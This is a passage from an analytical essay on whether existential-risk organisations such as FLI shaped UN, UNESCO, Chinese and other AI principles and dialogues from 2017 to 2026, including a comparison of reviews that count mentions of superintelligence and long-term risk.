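- **A policy dialogue.** Governments and other groups would meet twice a year to compare their approaches. States could also report AI incidents that had exceeded their agencies' ability to respond.

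The other five were an exchange for technical standards, a network for training, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The members also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

They went further than Guterres had on long-term risk. They wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", and they wanted global rules to prevent arms races and a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights, a danger close to the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled.

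However, the members used the point about control to argue for accountability and international cooperation in general. They did not describe a superintelligent system or propose limits on building one. Their summary listed the newer risks of AI as false statements by chatbots, disinformation, threats to peace and security, and energy use. Tallinn may have had some influence on the sentence about control, but other members had their own reasons to say that companies do not fully understand their products.

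### The Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

FLI's best-documented contribution to the UN's work came after the Roadmap. In 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, as part of a UN summit on the future. To prepare for it, FLI organized a virtual consultation of 41 people from 25 non-profits, universities, companies and international organizations, and the UN published the resulting submission. It covered transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity, among other topics. The participants also proposed commitments for the UN, regulators, independent third parties and the companies that develop and use AI.

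FLI's own feedback to the UN covered four subjects: identifying and reducing risks, technological partnership, shared benefits, and loyalty. FLI used "loyalty" to mean that an AI system should serve the person who relies on it and not secretly favour the company that made it. An assistant would be disloyal if it recommended a loan because the lender paid its maker. FLI could raise catastrophic risks under the first subject, but the other three would have suited an ordinary consumer group.

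The Compact included a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025), from IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations, traces both to the Advisory Body's recommendations. The General Assembly established them by resolution in August 2025. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Global Dialogue, which has no power to make rules, as a platform where governments and others can discuss cooperation and share what they have learned.

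The connection between the Roadmap and these institutions is therefore unusually clear. Guterres proposed a body in 2020, that body recommended two more in 2024, and governments created them. In most other cases from 2016–2020, a set of principles led only to more principles. The connection between FLI and the Roadmap is weaker. FLI can fairly claim to have helped lead the discussion that produced the proposal, but it cannot show that the UN would have acted differently without FLI.

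Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. They briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Bengio, who warns that humans could lose control of AI, signed FLI's pause letter in 2023. His position gives long-term concerns a far more prominent advocate than they had in 2020. But he had an international reputation long before he took up the issue, so his appointment is poor evidence of FLI's influence.

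The Panel presented its first report at the opening Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. According to IISD (2026), the scientists warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities. This warning is much closer to what FLI had been saying since 2017 than anything in the Roadmap's summary. It also came after several years of rapid AI progress, which had persuaded many people who had never dealt with FLI.

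By the time of the Dialogue, FLI was one of many participants in the UN's work on AI. Organizations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, according to IT-Online (2026), a South African news site. Governments differed from all the other groups in the priority they gave to building capacity, the first of the three aims from 2020. Research centres proposed designs for the meeting. In January 2026, for instance, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) set out a sequence of steps to make the process practical and predictable.

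At a side event, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, cited an FLI project with MAPAI-India as an example of how a wide range of people can help build "plural, democratic AI systems", according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's (2026) summary of the day. She belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that published an open letter with FLI in 2024 about threats to humanity's existence, so she was not a neutral observer. The project concerned public participation, which critics had found lacking at the Asilomar meeting.

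### Autonomous weapons

Before the Roadmap, FLI had also begun campaigning at the UN against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision on each target. In 2015 it published an open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Stuart Russell in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people by their faces. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva while governments were meeting there to discuss such weapons. In 2018 FLI launched a pledge not to take part in making them.

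The governments met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a new rule. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but by the end of 2020 they had not agreed to negotiate a ban.

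The Future of Life Institute says in *United Nations* that it works with UN agencies and under the Convention towards better governance of autonomous weapons, but it does not claim a particular result there. Recommendation 3C did contain the campaign's central demand, that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. However, the Panel had a more direct source for that idea in Gill, who helped to run its secretariat and was also chairing the governments' talks on autonomous weapons. Many other groups, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had been asking for the same thing for years.

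Autonomous weapons had advantages over superintelligence as a subject for FLI. Armies were already developing them, diplomats had a treaty to work with, and anyone could understand the danger from a film a few minutes long. Negotiating limits on them was also a small trial of the kind of agreement FLI wanted for advanced AI, since each country had to give up something its rivals might keep. FLI's Asilomar list included a principle against an arms race in these weapons, but placed it among the ethical principles rather than the longer-term ones.

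### UNESCO's recommendation on ethics

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, wrote its own text while the round tables were under way. It appointed 24 experts in March 2020, consulted the public on their draft that summer, and sent a revised version to governments in September. Its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Like the OECD's principles, it is not legally binding.

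The available evidence does not show that any existential-risk organization influenced the draft. FLI describes its later feedback on the Compact in some detail but mentions UNESCO only as a partner in proposing the advisory body. The expert most likely to have raised the subject was Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher interested in the long-term future of AI, who did not need FLI to introduce him to it.

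In one sentence of the adopted text, governments acknowledged that in the long term AI systems could challenge people's special sense of experience and agency, and so affect how people understand themselves and their dignity. Governments also wrote that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, much as the High-level Panel had recommended two years earlier.

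## Work with Chinese institutions

Yi Zeng, one of UNESCO's experts in 2020, had already led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which encourage research on the risks of superintelligence. Western existential-risk organizations had some contact with Chinese researchers by then, but no public record shows that they influenced the clause on superintelligence. Clearer results of their work include translations, a paper that Cambridge researchers wrote with Zeng, and the involvement of a few people who later organized talks on AI safety between China and the West.

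### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organization. The release note in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* names only him, as lead drafter. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that opened in 2018 with government support, released the principles on 25 May 2019, three days after governments adopted the OECD's. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) that BAAI released them jointly with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

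The list has seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most of them, such as fairness, transparency and security, would have fitted into the OECD's text. Others are less common, including calls for open platforms to prevent monopolies and for caution with uses that could greatly affect jobs. The preamble refers to a "community of common destiny", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's foreign policy. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) called the list a step in the right direction but not enough.

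The final principle, "Long-term Planning", is to encourage continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" and to consider "strategic designs" that would keep AI beneficial to society and nature. A month earlier, the EU's experts had moved superintelligence into a footnote and added that many people found it unrealistic, a remark that Zeng's text doesn't include.

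The clause is also less demanding than FLI's Asilomar list, which called for strict controls on self-improving systems and for work to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. The Beijing text doesn't mention catastrophe or extinction, and a company could satisfy the clause by funding a single study. Another principle calls for global cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Because it covers only a "malicious" race, a government that considers its own programme peaceful can go on competing.

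Zeng was on the expert committee that issued the national governance principles of June 2019, according to New America's translation, along with other academics and people from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. The committee also asked for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI, but did not use the word "superintelligence". Zeng told China Daily that the world needed a collaborative mechanism to govern AI, and that many AI scientists had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work.

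### Influence or parallel thinking

Few people outside existential-risk circles were asking for clauses on superintelligence in 2019, so this one could plausibly have come from a Western source. But those circles had little direct contact with Chinese institutions before then. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), found that only one of more than 150 people at the Asilomar meeting worked at a Chinese institution. This was Andrew Ng of Baidu, who soon left the company. None of the 37 researchers in FLI's safety grant programme did their research in China. Three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all of them at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

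Chinese readers nevertheless knew the Western texts. In November 2017 Tencent's research institute and academics from a government institute published a book on AI strategy, with a chapter discussing the Asilomar principles in detail. They called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose drafts at the time still included a chapter on superintelligence.

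FLI later invited people from the same Tencent institute to its 2019 meeting in Puerto Rico, where it lists Xiongshan Cai and Jeff Cao as participants. Cao also belonged to China's national AI standardization group. Tencent was in the industry league that helped to unveil the Beijing principles four months later, so FLI was connected through Tencent to the organizations behind them. There is no evidence that this connection extended to Zeng.

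Zeng had co-written a comparison of existing AI principles in 2018, so he had very likely read FLI's list for himself. He also had his own reasons to think about advanced AI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* describes his Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which aim at mutual respect, empathy and altruism between people and machines. They include the ideas that an AI should have privacy and that people should not be biased against machines. The report relates this to a belief in Chinese Buddhism that everything can become enlightened. FLI's list is about keeping control of AI and sharing its benefits, and does not cover obligations that people might have to machines.

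The Tencent book points to another motive. It called for China to go from "being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation, and linked leadership on ethics and safety to gaining a strategic advantage. A government or company with that aim would cover every subject in the foreign texts, including superintelligence, whether or not it worried about extinction. Zeng's own writing makes this a poor explanation of his interest, but it may help explain why the institutions around him accepted the clause.

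### Ding and Tse as interpreters

Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who translates Chinese texts on AI, wrote his report mainly for Western readers. He set out to correct four beliefs: that China's AI planning began with a national plan in July 2017, that the central government directs everything, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that nobody in China discussed ethics or safety. The arms race belief mattered most to his colleagues at FHI, who had long worried about a race to build advanced AI.

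To test it, Ding estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability from four "drivers". He averaged a few measures for each driver, then averaged the four results:

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production and of funding for one kind of chip maker | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Share of mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
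| Research | Share of AI experts and of presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Share of AI companies, past investment and 2017 start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as high as the United States. Some people in the industry argued that data mattered most, so Ding calculated how much more important than the other drivers it would have to be for the two countries to score the same. If *w* is the weight of data and each other driver has a weight of 1, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 (China) = 5.5*w* + 124.6 (United States), which makes *w* about 5.2. Ding wrote that data would have to be "over four times" as important as any other driver.

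Ding called the index a first attempt, and some of its measures are crude. The number of phone users is a poor indicator of data quality. The commercial score averages China's 6.6% share of investment from 2012 to 2016 with its 48% share of start-up funding in 2017, which hides how fast the country was catching up. Ranking two countries in a table may also encourage readers to think in terms of a race. Ding tried to prevent this by stressing that China was a major market for American AI hardware, that investors in each country backed the other's start-ups, and that researchers around the world wrote papers together.

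Ding later translated various Chinese documents on AI and published a newsletter, *ChinAI*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) interviewed him more than once for its podcast, including in *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, and published a page on Chinese AI policy. The interviews and the page are the clearest examples of FLI's interest in China, but their audience was English-speaking.

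Brian Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's Charter and advised several authors of books or papers on AI about publishing in China. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, adds that he had been a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI (PAI). Ding thanked him for the points on China's low engagement with Western discussions of AI safety.

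The Charter was a good choice for translation. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Such public promises were rare, and Chinese researchers could now read this one in their own language. It may not have reassured them, since OpenAI would decide whether a Chinese project counted as value-aligned. There seems to be no evidence of how Chinese laboratories received the Charter.

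### The Cambridge paper on cooperation

Cambridge had the closest academic tie to Zeng. Its researchers worked with him through the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. In July 2019, seven weeks after the Beijing principles appeared, several of them attended a two-day workshop on trust between cultures. The scholars there came from universities in Britain, mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan. Several said that the organizers of some Western meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI had excluded Chinese participants.

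The workshop led to *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu of Cambridge, with Zeng and Zhe Liu of Peking University. The paper traces the mistrust between China and the United States to political rivalry and to a belief that Eastern and Western values cannot be reconciled. It acknowledges real disagreements but argues that misunderstandings do more harm than people usually suppose. CSER's *Overcoming barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI* warns that countries that see themselves in a race may invest too little in safety, which was the concern that mattered to people worried about existential risk.

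China's 2017 AI plan aimed for the country to become "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but a widely used English version mistranslated this as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government meant to "dominate the industries of AI". Correcting the translation is useful, but it does not remove the rivalry. Ding, who worked from Chinese sources, also concluded that the plan showed an ambition to lead the world.

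They also discussed China's social credit system, which was a collection of separate schemes, many of them run by financial institutions or aimed at fraud and corruption in local government, though Western journalists often described it as a single score for 1.4 billion people. They pointed out that the Chinese police ministry had banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect personal data. The ban shows that Chinese officials care about privacy when companies are the threat, but it is poor evidence about limits on the state's own access to data, which is what most Western critics worry about.

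ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. They took this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges often agree on a case while disagreeing about theory, and from the philosopher John Rawls, who called the result an "overlapping consensus". Their main example is human rights, which Western philosophers and Buddhists can both support even though Western philosophers tend to give the individual a special place in the universe and Buddhists do not. In the same way, one government might refuse to let AI launch nuclear weapons out of duty to civilians, and another out of fear of losing control of its own forces.

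They did not want the same rules for every use of AI. Countries might reasonably make different trade-offs in health care, for instance, but automated targeting is different because each army may gain from adopting it while all become less safe.

The philosopher Wong had objected in 2009 that norms of this kind risk becoming so "thin" that they have no moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is stronger when several traditions each have substantial reasons to support it, but agreed that a text everyone signs for empty reasons would be a problem. The reply is persuasive for human rights in philosophy, but a government's signature does not show whether its reasons are substantial or empty.

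Their historical examples are uneven too. They cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement between countries with different ethics, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Cold War arms control is a better example, because rivals with opposed ideologies did limit their weapons. However, each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, and nobody had a comparable way to check whether a laboratory was following AI principles.

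They made four recommendations to universities and researchers:

1. Start joint research projects, for example on how hopes and fears about AI differ between cultures, and on which issues need global rules.
2. Translate important papers and policy documents into several languages, as Ding and Tse were doing.
3. Rotate major AI conferences between continents. They welcomed the decision to hold a leading machine learning conference in Ethiopia in 2020, though the pandemic then moved it online.
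4. Set up exchange programmes for doctoral students and junior researchers. The only one they knew of that focused on AI ethics and governance was at the Berggruen Institute's China centre.

Academics could take these modest steps without a ministry's permission. The paper acknowledged that the steps would not overcome every barrier, and it left the politics of power between states and companies to later research.

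The paper's argument is weakest on the subject that most concerned the existential-risk organizations. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had argued that most present uses of AI did not require global consensus on shared values. But they also wrote that superintelligent systems might pose catastrophic risks, and that the need to align them with human values would make such consensus much more urgent. They suggested looking for ways to design systems that respect values people do not share, but did not explain how. Their practical advice was to start building the necessary relationships early, since this might take decades.

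The paper had little effect outside specialist circles. About two and a half years later, Gabbott called it "fairly remarkable" in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* and was surprised at how few people had noticed it. The collaboration continued through a series of workshops, which Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh supported with Zeng's side until 2022, according to *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023). The last workshop had speakers from Malaysia, South Africa, Brazil, Russia, Britain and the United States.

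### The same words under a different state

An objection harder to answer than Wong's is that Chinese and Western institutions may endorse the same principles but act in opposite ways. Under the Beijing principles, developers should sufficiently respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights," but the principles do not specify who decides what is sufficient. In China, the Communist Party has final authority. The national plan that promised ethical norms for AI also gave the technology an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. Ding described how the central government was using party committees and special shareholdings to gain more influence over large technology companies.

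*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* quotes a Chinese national textbook on engineering ethics, which teaches that "responsibility precedes freedom" and "the group precedes the individual". Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in 2019 that China should share its wisdom on AI ethics with the world, including the government's twelve "core socialist values". Someone who puts the group before the individual could read a privacy principle as a rule that binds companies but that the police may set aside.

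Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, served on the committee that issued the national principles, which call for respect for privacy. Four months later the United States restricted exports to Megvii, alleging that its technology was used in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii objected. Whether or not the allegation was true, a founder's role in issuing such principles is little evidence of who a company's customers are.

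The problem also affects military AI, where ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought agreement was most necessary. They noted that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. A campaigner and a Chinese diplomat could therefore both call for a "ban" when only the campaigner meant to stop the weapons from being made.

American agencies and companies have also signed principles that their critics say they break, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues listed American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice among the causes of mistrust. Participants in the research for *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that widely adopted frameworks often fail elsewhere because they assume one culture's idea of harm or fairness. So some of the variation comes from real differences in values, which critics of the Chinese government should not dismiss as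 a pretext. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), a commentary in the same journal volume as the Cambridge paper, argues for governing AI through human rights but says that this cannot succeed without attention to cultural values.

The objection matters less to existential-risk organizations on some subjects than on others. Even a government that spies on its citizens has no obvious interest in losing control of a superintelligent system, so it may mean the same thing as its critics when it calls for controllable AI. But outsiders would still need a way to check, and neither the Beijing principles nor the Cambridge paper provides one.

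### Baidu in the Partnership on AI

Chinese companies could also meet Western safety researchers at the American-led Partnership on AI (PAI). Baidu joined in October 2018, and Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* (2018) dates the announcement to the 16th, though PAI already had a member from Hong Kong. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency should not be an afterthought. PAI said Baidu's admission began its entry into China and that it would add more Chinese members. Its director, Terah Lyons, thought any conversation about the future of AI was incomplete without China.

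Baidu and FHI were both members of PAI for well over a year. Baidu's staff were to join PAI's working groups, one of which covered safety-critical AI, the subject FHI had chosen. No published PAI work seems to record anything Baidu and FHI did together.

Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020, citing the cost of membership and its own finances. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* points out that its departure left the group without a Chinese presence, and observers suspected that worsening relations between the United States and China were the reason. Baidu is one of China's largest internet companies, so the fee was unlikely to be a serious burden. Both explanations may be true, since a company can decide that a fee is not worth paying for meetings that have become politically awkward. Baidu told reporters that it was discussing renewal, according to IndiaAI, but no source shows that it rejoined.

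### Later dialogues on AI safety

Several people from this small network later worked on much larger contacts. Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and remained an affiliate of GovAI. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng had been a research fellow at FHI. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she manages Concordia's dealings with the UN, the international AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet without official status. She also helped write the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review supported by 30 countries, the UN and the EU.

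That report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, has since entered the Chinese debate about official talks. AI Safety in China's *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* describes a May 2026 essay from a leading Chinese foreign policy institute that cites the report. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, proposed organizing the new talks with Washington around the report's three categories of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Ng was one of the report's many writers, so this connection through Ng does not prove that FHI shaped Chinese policy.

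Zhang, who had left Baidu for Tsinghua, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Fynn Heide, a GovAI research scholar, went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), also from October 2023, drew on past diplomacy to advise organizers of such events. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. FLI's principle on recursive self-improvement had covered the same danger, and the signatories this time included leading Chinese scientists.

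Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have led separate talks on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva, AI security and US-China dialogue*. No existential-risk organization appears to have founded them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West.

The American and Chinese governments were slower, holding their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that China complained about American controls on chip exports and the United States raised the misuse of AI. Two years passed without another round. After President Trump's visit in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue. An American official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* said it would aim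 to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a narrower subject than the loss of human control.

No public record links FHI, FLI, CSER or GovAI to the decision to hold these official talks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* suggests that such a link would be hard to make partly because the researchers who attend unofficial dialogues work in largely separate circles from the specialists who brief Congress on AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has a single body able to combine technical testing of models with national security authority and diplomacy, so even a well-briefed official may have nobody suitable to send.

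## How much the principles said about long-term risk

Most AI principles from before 2020 called for safety, but few mentioned superintelligence or human extinction. Researchers published at least five reviews of such principles between 2018 and 2023. Their counts are good evidence that ordinary concerns such as privacy and fairness dominated, but most of the reviewers had no category for long-term concerns, so the counts are much weaker evidence about those.

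### Five reviews of AI principles

Yi Zeng co-wrote the earliest review, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), which came out five months before the Beijing principles. The researchers collected 27 sets of principles and searched them for keywords on ten topics. To catch synonyms, they used software to rank other words by how similarly they were used to each keyword, and included those ranked above the first word with an obviously different meaning. They counted a set as covering a topic if any of these words appeared in it even once. By this measure, most of the sets did not cover AGI and superintelligence, one of the ten topics.

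The other reviewers read the texts themselves. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) picked 21 texts he considered relevant to the international debate and marked which of 22 issues each discussed. He ignored passing mentions unless a text was so short that it contained little else. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents and sorted their contents under eleven principles.

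The largest review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covers 200 documents from 37 countries, 129 of them from 2017 to 2019. Team members divided up the reading, and one person then checked all the results. The paper also summarises Fjeld and colleagues' (2020) review of 36 documents, the Harvard survey that critics of the Asilomar principles had cited.

| Review | Texts | Method | Safety | General AI and existential risk |
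|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | Keyword search on ten topics | One topic, which includes human control | A separate topic, missing from most texts |
| Hagendorff | 21 | One reader, 22 issues | 15 texts (71%), with cybersecurity | He found no discussion in any text |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Readers, eleven principles | 60 texts (71%), with security and other harms | No category |
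| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Readers, eight themes | 81%, with security | No theme |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Readers, 17 principles and a label for short-term or long-term concerns | 78%, with reliability, security and trustworthiness | 2% purely long-term, 52% mixed |

The figures for safety are similar, although the samples differ in size and selection. A later version of Hagendorff's review found safety in 73% of its 22 texts, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6)* (2022). These percentages alone do not show that the existential-risk organizations had persuaded most drafters.

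### What counts as safety

Jobin and colleagues counted safety under "non-maleficence", the duty to avoid harm, along with security, protection, precaution and bodily integrity. The harms they found in the texts were mostly discrimination, violations of privacy and physical injury. A text in which a company promised to protect its customers from hackers would count toward the total of 60, and so would one in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for plans against extinction.

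The reviewers also counted some long-term concerns under other headings. Jobin and colleagues put aligning AI with human values under beneficence, as a way of doing good. Zeng and colleagues linked FLI's principle on avoiding races to collaboration. They also noticed that a keyword search can confuse opposite ideas. FLI used "self-improvement" for something dangerous in AI systems, whereas the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asked its members for self-improvement.

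Corrêa's team described its principle of "human-centeredness/alignment" as a catch-all. One of their examples is IBM's advice that designers align AI with the "norms and values of your user group", a standard that a polite shopping assistant would meet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was worried about the much harder problem of aligning systems that might be far more capable than their makers.

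The total for safety could therefore be higher or lower than the number of drafters who were thinking about loss of control. The phrase "human control" is ambiguous too, although counts of it look more useful. Fjeld and colleagues found that theme in 69% of their documents. In its second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE recommended that AI "always be subordinate to human judgment and control", but that sentence is about whether machines should have rights like those of people, not whether anyone could stop a dangerous one.

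Corrêa's team came closest to measuring long-term concerns, by labelling each document as short-term, long-term or both. The "both" label covered existential risk but also job losses, autonomous weapons, environmental damage and threats to democracy, so a ministry's paper on retraining workers could have been grouped with a warning about extinction. The share of documents that mention existential risk could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over half.

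Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the documents they reviewed paid little attention to long-term effects, citing a figure of 1.5%, or three documents out of 200. By their breakdown, two came from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. The figure is poor evidence for their conclusion because it leaves out any document that also dealt with present problems, as the Asilomar principles did. The conclusion may still be right, since Zeng's team reached a similar one by searching for the relevant words.

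They suggested four possible reasons for the neglect: people in AI might think the problems aren't real, think they aren't urgent, have more pressing ones, or not know about them. Ignorance is the least convincing explanation for the drafters of principles. Jobin and colleagues found that 88% of the 84 documents appeared after 2016, so most of the drafters could have read FLI's list. If they borrowed from it, they usually left out the last five principles.

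### Clauses the reviewers missed

Hagendorff's own sample contradicts his claim that none of the guidelines discussed "a malevolent AGI or existential threats", which he considered their most striking omission. In that sample, the Asilomar principles mention existential risks, and the Beijing principles mention superintelligence. OpenAI's Charter is largely about AGI, and IEEE's 2016 draft had a whole chapter on superintelligence. The 2016 White House report described people going extinct, though only to set the idea aside.

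That makes at least five of the 21 texts. The EU guidelines may be a sixth, since Hagendorff dates them 2018, the year of the draft with the long-term passage. His rule against counting passing mentions does not explain the mistake, because he relaxed it for very short texts, and by his own count the Asilomar list has 646 words and the Beijing list 766.

His use of the word "malevolent" is a partial defence, because none of these texts is about an evil machine, and MIRI had told the White House to disregard that scenario. But he also wrote "existential threats", and the Asilomar list uses nearly the same words.

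He suggested that the subject was missing because computer scientists had written most of the guidelines, and that people without technical experience were more likely to fear superintelligence. The IEEE chapter does not fit this explanation, since two of its six authors were professors of computer science. Corrêa and colleagues later repeated his finding that the guidelines lacked discussion of long-term risks, without correcting it.

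Other reviewers missed passages on superintelligence because they looked at only part of a text. Zeng and colleagues used the general principles from IEEE's second draft, so their search did not cover the draft's chapter on superintelligence. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting principles into practice, describes the Beijing principles as remarkably similar to a common framework. But its comparison table covers only the Beijing principles on research and development, and the clause on superintelligence is among those on governance.

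Hagendorff's better explanation is that guidelines favour problems engineers already know how to treat. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 texts he reviewed, and companies sell or give away tools for all three. Nobody had a tool for controlling a superintelligent system. The theory doesn't explain why the common good and sustainability, which no software can deliver, appear in 15 texts, the same number as safety.

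### Six texts compared

Reading a few well-known texts closely avoids most of these problems. In the table, an organization counts as present if it convened the drafting or one of its people had a seat in the drafting group.

| Text | Long-term risk mentioned? | Form of words | Existential-risk organization present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Yes | Planning for "catastrophic or existential risks"; limits on superintelligence | Yes, FLI was the host |
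| *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition, 2019 | No | The drafts had a chapter on superintelligence, which IEEE dropped | Yes, people from MIRI and FLI chaired the committee that wrote the chapter |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Yes, briefly | "Potential longer-term concerns", with AGI and superintelligence in a footnote | Yes, Jaan Tallinn was a member, and two Cambridge researchers gave advice |
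| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | No | Future implications "may be hard to foresee" | No |
| Beijing principles, 2019 | Yes | Research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence | None on record |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Not as loss of control | AI may in the long term affect people's sense of agency and dignity | None on record |

The Beijing principles are the clearest case of a document that mentions long-term risk although no existential-risk organization took part. In a 2018 review of 27 sets of principles, Zeng and his co-authors recommended long-term planning and "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence. The Beijing clause is titled "Long-term Planning" and calls for "strategic designs", so the wording probably came from Zeng. FLI may still have had some influence through its Asilomar principles, the first of the 27 sets in the review.

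### Whether presence goes with mention

Long-term risk appears in two of the three texts with an existential-risk organization present, and in one of the three without. This is a weak link in the expected direction, and chance could easily have produced it. If presence made no difference and the three texts mentioning long-term risk were a random selection from the six, at least two would come from the group with an organization present in 10 of the 20 possible selections, or half the time.

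The result also depends on a few debatable decisions. If IEEE's drafts were counted instead of its first edition, all three documents with an existential-risk organization present would mention long-term risk, against one of the three without, a difference that would arise by chance one time in five. If IEEE's first edition were kept and UNESCO's sentence on agency were counted as a mention of long-term risk, the figure would be two of three in both groups, leaving no link.

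More cases would only partly help, because these texts are not independent of each other. Zeng studied the Asilomar list before working on the Beijing principles, and later served as one of UNESCO's experts. The participants counted as "present" also had very different amounts of power. FLI chose the guests at Asilomar and polled them, whereas Tallinn was one of 52 people in a group that worked by consensus.

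The kind of author may matter as much as who took part. Researchers led the drafting of the two lists that treat superintelligence most openly, Asilomar and Beijing, and no government had to approve either text line by line. Governments adopted the OECD and UNESCO texts, and neither mentions superintelligence. The Asilomar and Beijing lists are very short, while the OECD's text has over 3,000 words by Hagendorff's count and IEEE's first edition over 100,000, so length does not explain the difference.

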